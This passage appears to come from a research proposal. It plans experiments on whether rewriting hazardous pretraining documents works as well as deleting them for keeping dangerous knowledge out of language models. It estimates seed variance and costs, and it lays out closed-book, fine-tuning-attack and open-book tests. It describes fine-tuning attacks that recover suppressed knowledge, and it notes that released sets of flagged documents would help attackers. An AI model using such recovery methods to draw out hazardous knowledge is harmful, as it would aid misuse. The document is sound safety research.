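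Researchers often save money by measuring the spread between seeds only in their smallest model. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of cleaning web text, did this with five seeds per corpus. This could miss problems that appear only in larger models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes and found two clear outliers, both at the largest size, 410 million weights, and both disrupted by sudden jumps in the loss. With three runs per arm, one such failure could decide the result, so the experimenters should say in advance how they will handle it.

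A single run can at least show which tests are noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models with a billion weights each, varying either the starting weights or the data order. Tests whose scores fluctuated more between the last saved copies of one run also tended to vary more from run to run. Averaging the scores of several late saved copies reduces some of the noise but can't replace a second run.

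Fine-tuning attacks also add variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with different seeds and tested it on 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error from the choice of questions. Each attack therefore needs repeating, but ten attacks on one model still test only one pretraining run.

### What would it cost?

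A full *Deep Ignorance* run takes 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one run would cost about $62,500, and seven arms with three seeds each would cost $1.3 million.

Not every arm needs the same number of runs. The pass rule is the same as requiring

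$$R - 0.8D - 0.2U < 0$$

In this form, the test also allows for the uncertainty in the 9-point effect of deletion. The originals have a weight of only 0.2, so an unlucky run there would change the result little. Five runs each for deletion and faithful cautionary rewriting, plus one for the originals, would cost about $690,000. The other arms help explain the result and could be run later or on smaller models.

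If the flagged documents are of average length, *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 42 billion tokens of pretraining data. Rewriting them with an 8-billion-parameter model would take extra compute equal to roughly 4% of a full training run for each kind of rewrite.

Experimenters have cheaper options. The last row of this table is an estimate from the number of weights and training tokens in *DETER*.

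| Design | Chip-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run as in *Deep Ignorance* | 15,600 | $62,500 | $1.3 million |
| Annealing stage only | 1,400 | $5,700 | $120,000 |
| Model with a billion weights and a medical proxy | 90 | $350 | $7,400 |

**Small models with a medical proxy.** *DETER* trained its models on one to five chips, which is within reach of a university group. But in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights had learned too little for multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering worked, so an experiment with models this small has to rely on loss or answer likelihood. If rewriting clearly fails in a small model, that is useful evidence against it. A success would be much less convincing, because a small model may fail to learn facts that a large one would pick up from a rewrite.

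**Planted facts.** Invented facts allow a smaller experiment because experimenters can make the effect of deletion as large as they like. Suppose a model trained on the originals answers 60% of the questions about soaking times correctly, and one trained after deletion gets 25% by guessing. The drop is 35 points, so the 80% rule allows a margin of 7 points, and about 470 questions are enough even without pairing. A spread of 0.8 points between seeds hardly matters with a margin that large. As with any test on invented facts, the result may not carry over to a real subject.

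**Annealing only.** Experimenters could start from the released pre-annealing checkpoint of the blocklist-filtered *Deep Ignorance* model and anneal it on each version of the data. Each run would take one-eleventh of the tokens of a full run. Scores may also vary less between these short runs than between full runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a training run on three separate sets of ordinary text, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The three runs shared the first nine tenths of training, so that figure leaves out any variation from that part.

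This design applies only to hazardous text that arrives late in training, and it may be too weak to show a difference. No released model combines filtered pretraining with unfiltered annealing, so the effect of deleting documents only in annealing is unknown. If that deletion caused a drop of 4.5 points instead of 9, the margin would halve and the experiment would need four times as many questions. It would be sensible to spend $5,700 on the originals arm first to see how much the model learns.

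The experimenters would also have to identify the flagged documents on their own, because O'Brien and colleagues published their training mixtures and filtering code but not the set of removed documents. They withheld that set "in an abundance of caution", even though they had worked only with proxy knowledge. A ready-made collection would save an attacker the work of finding suitable text. A collection of faithful rewrites would do the same, so experimenters working with hazardous knowledge rather than a proxy should probably withhold those too.

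### How to read the three tests together

Rewriting should count as equal to deletion only if it passes the closed-book, fine-tuning and open-book tests. Requiring all three doesn't increase the risk of passing a bad method, but it makes a good method more likely to fail. If each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, a method that is as good as deletion passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power on each test, which takes nearly 60% more questions.

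In the table below, "same" means the rewriting arm passes the non-inferiority test, and "higher" means the whole confidence interval lies above the margin. In the fine-tuning test, each model is trained on some facts and questioned about others. The open-book column gives how much a model improves when it is shown a passage that contains only part of the answer.

| Closed-book score | Score after fine-tuning | Open-book gain | What it would mean for rewriting |
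|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | It works as well as deletion for this subject, model size and set of attacks |
| Same | Higher | Any | It hides the facts but leaves them in the weights |
| Same | Same | Higher | It removes the details but leaves background that helps a model use incomplete documents |
| Same | Same | Clearly lower | The model may be avoiding the subject, so the open-book test needs repeating after fine-tuning |
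| Higher | Higher | Any | The model learned hazardous facts from the rewrites |
| Higher | Same | Any | The higher closed-book score probably came from practice with such questions, which fine-tuning gave to every arm |
| Interval includes the margin on any test, with no "higher" result | | | No verdict without more questions or more runs |
| Deletion arm no better than the originals arm | | | No verdict, because the filter missed too much or the models learned too little |
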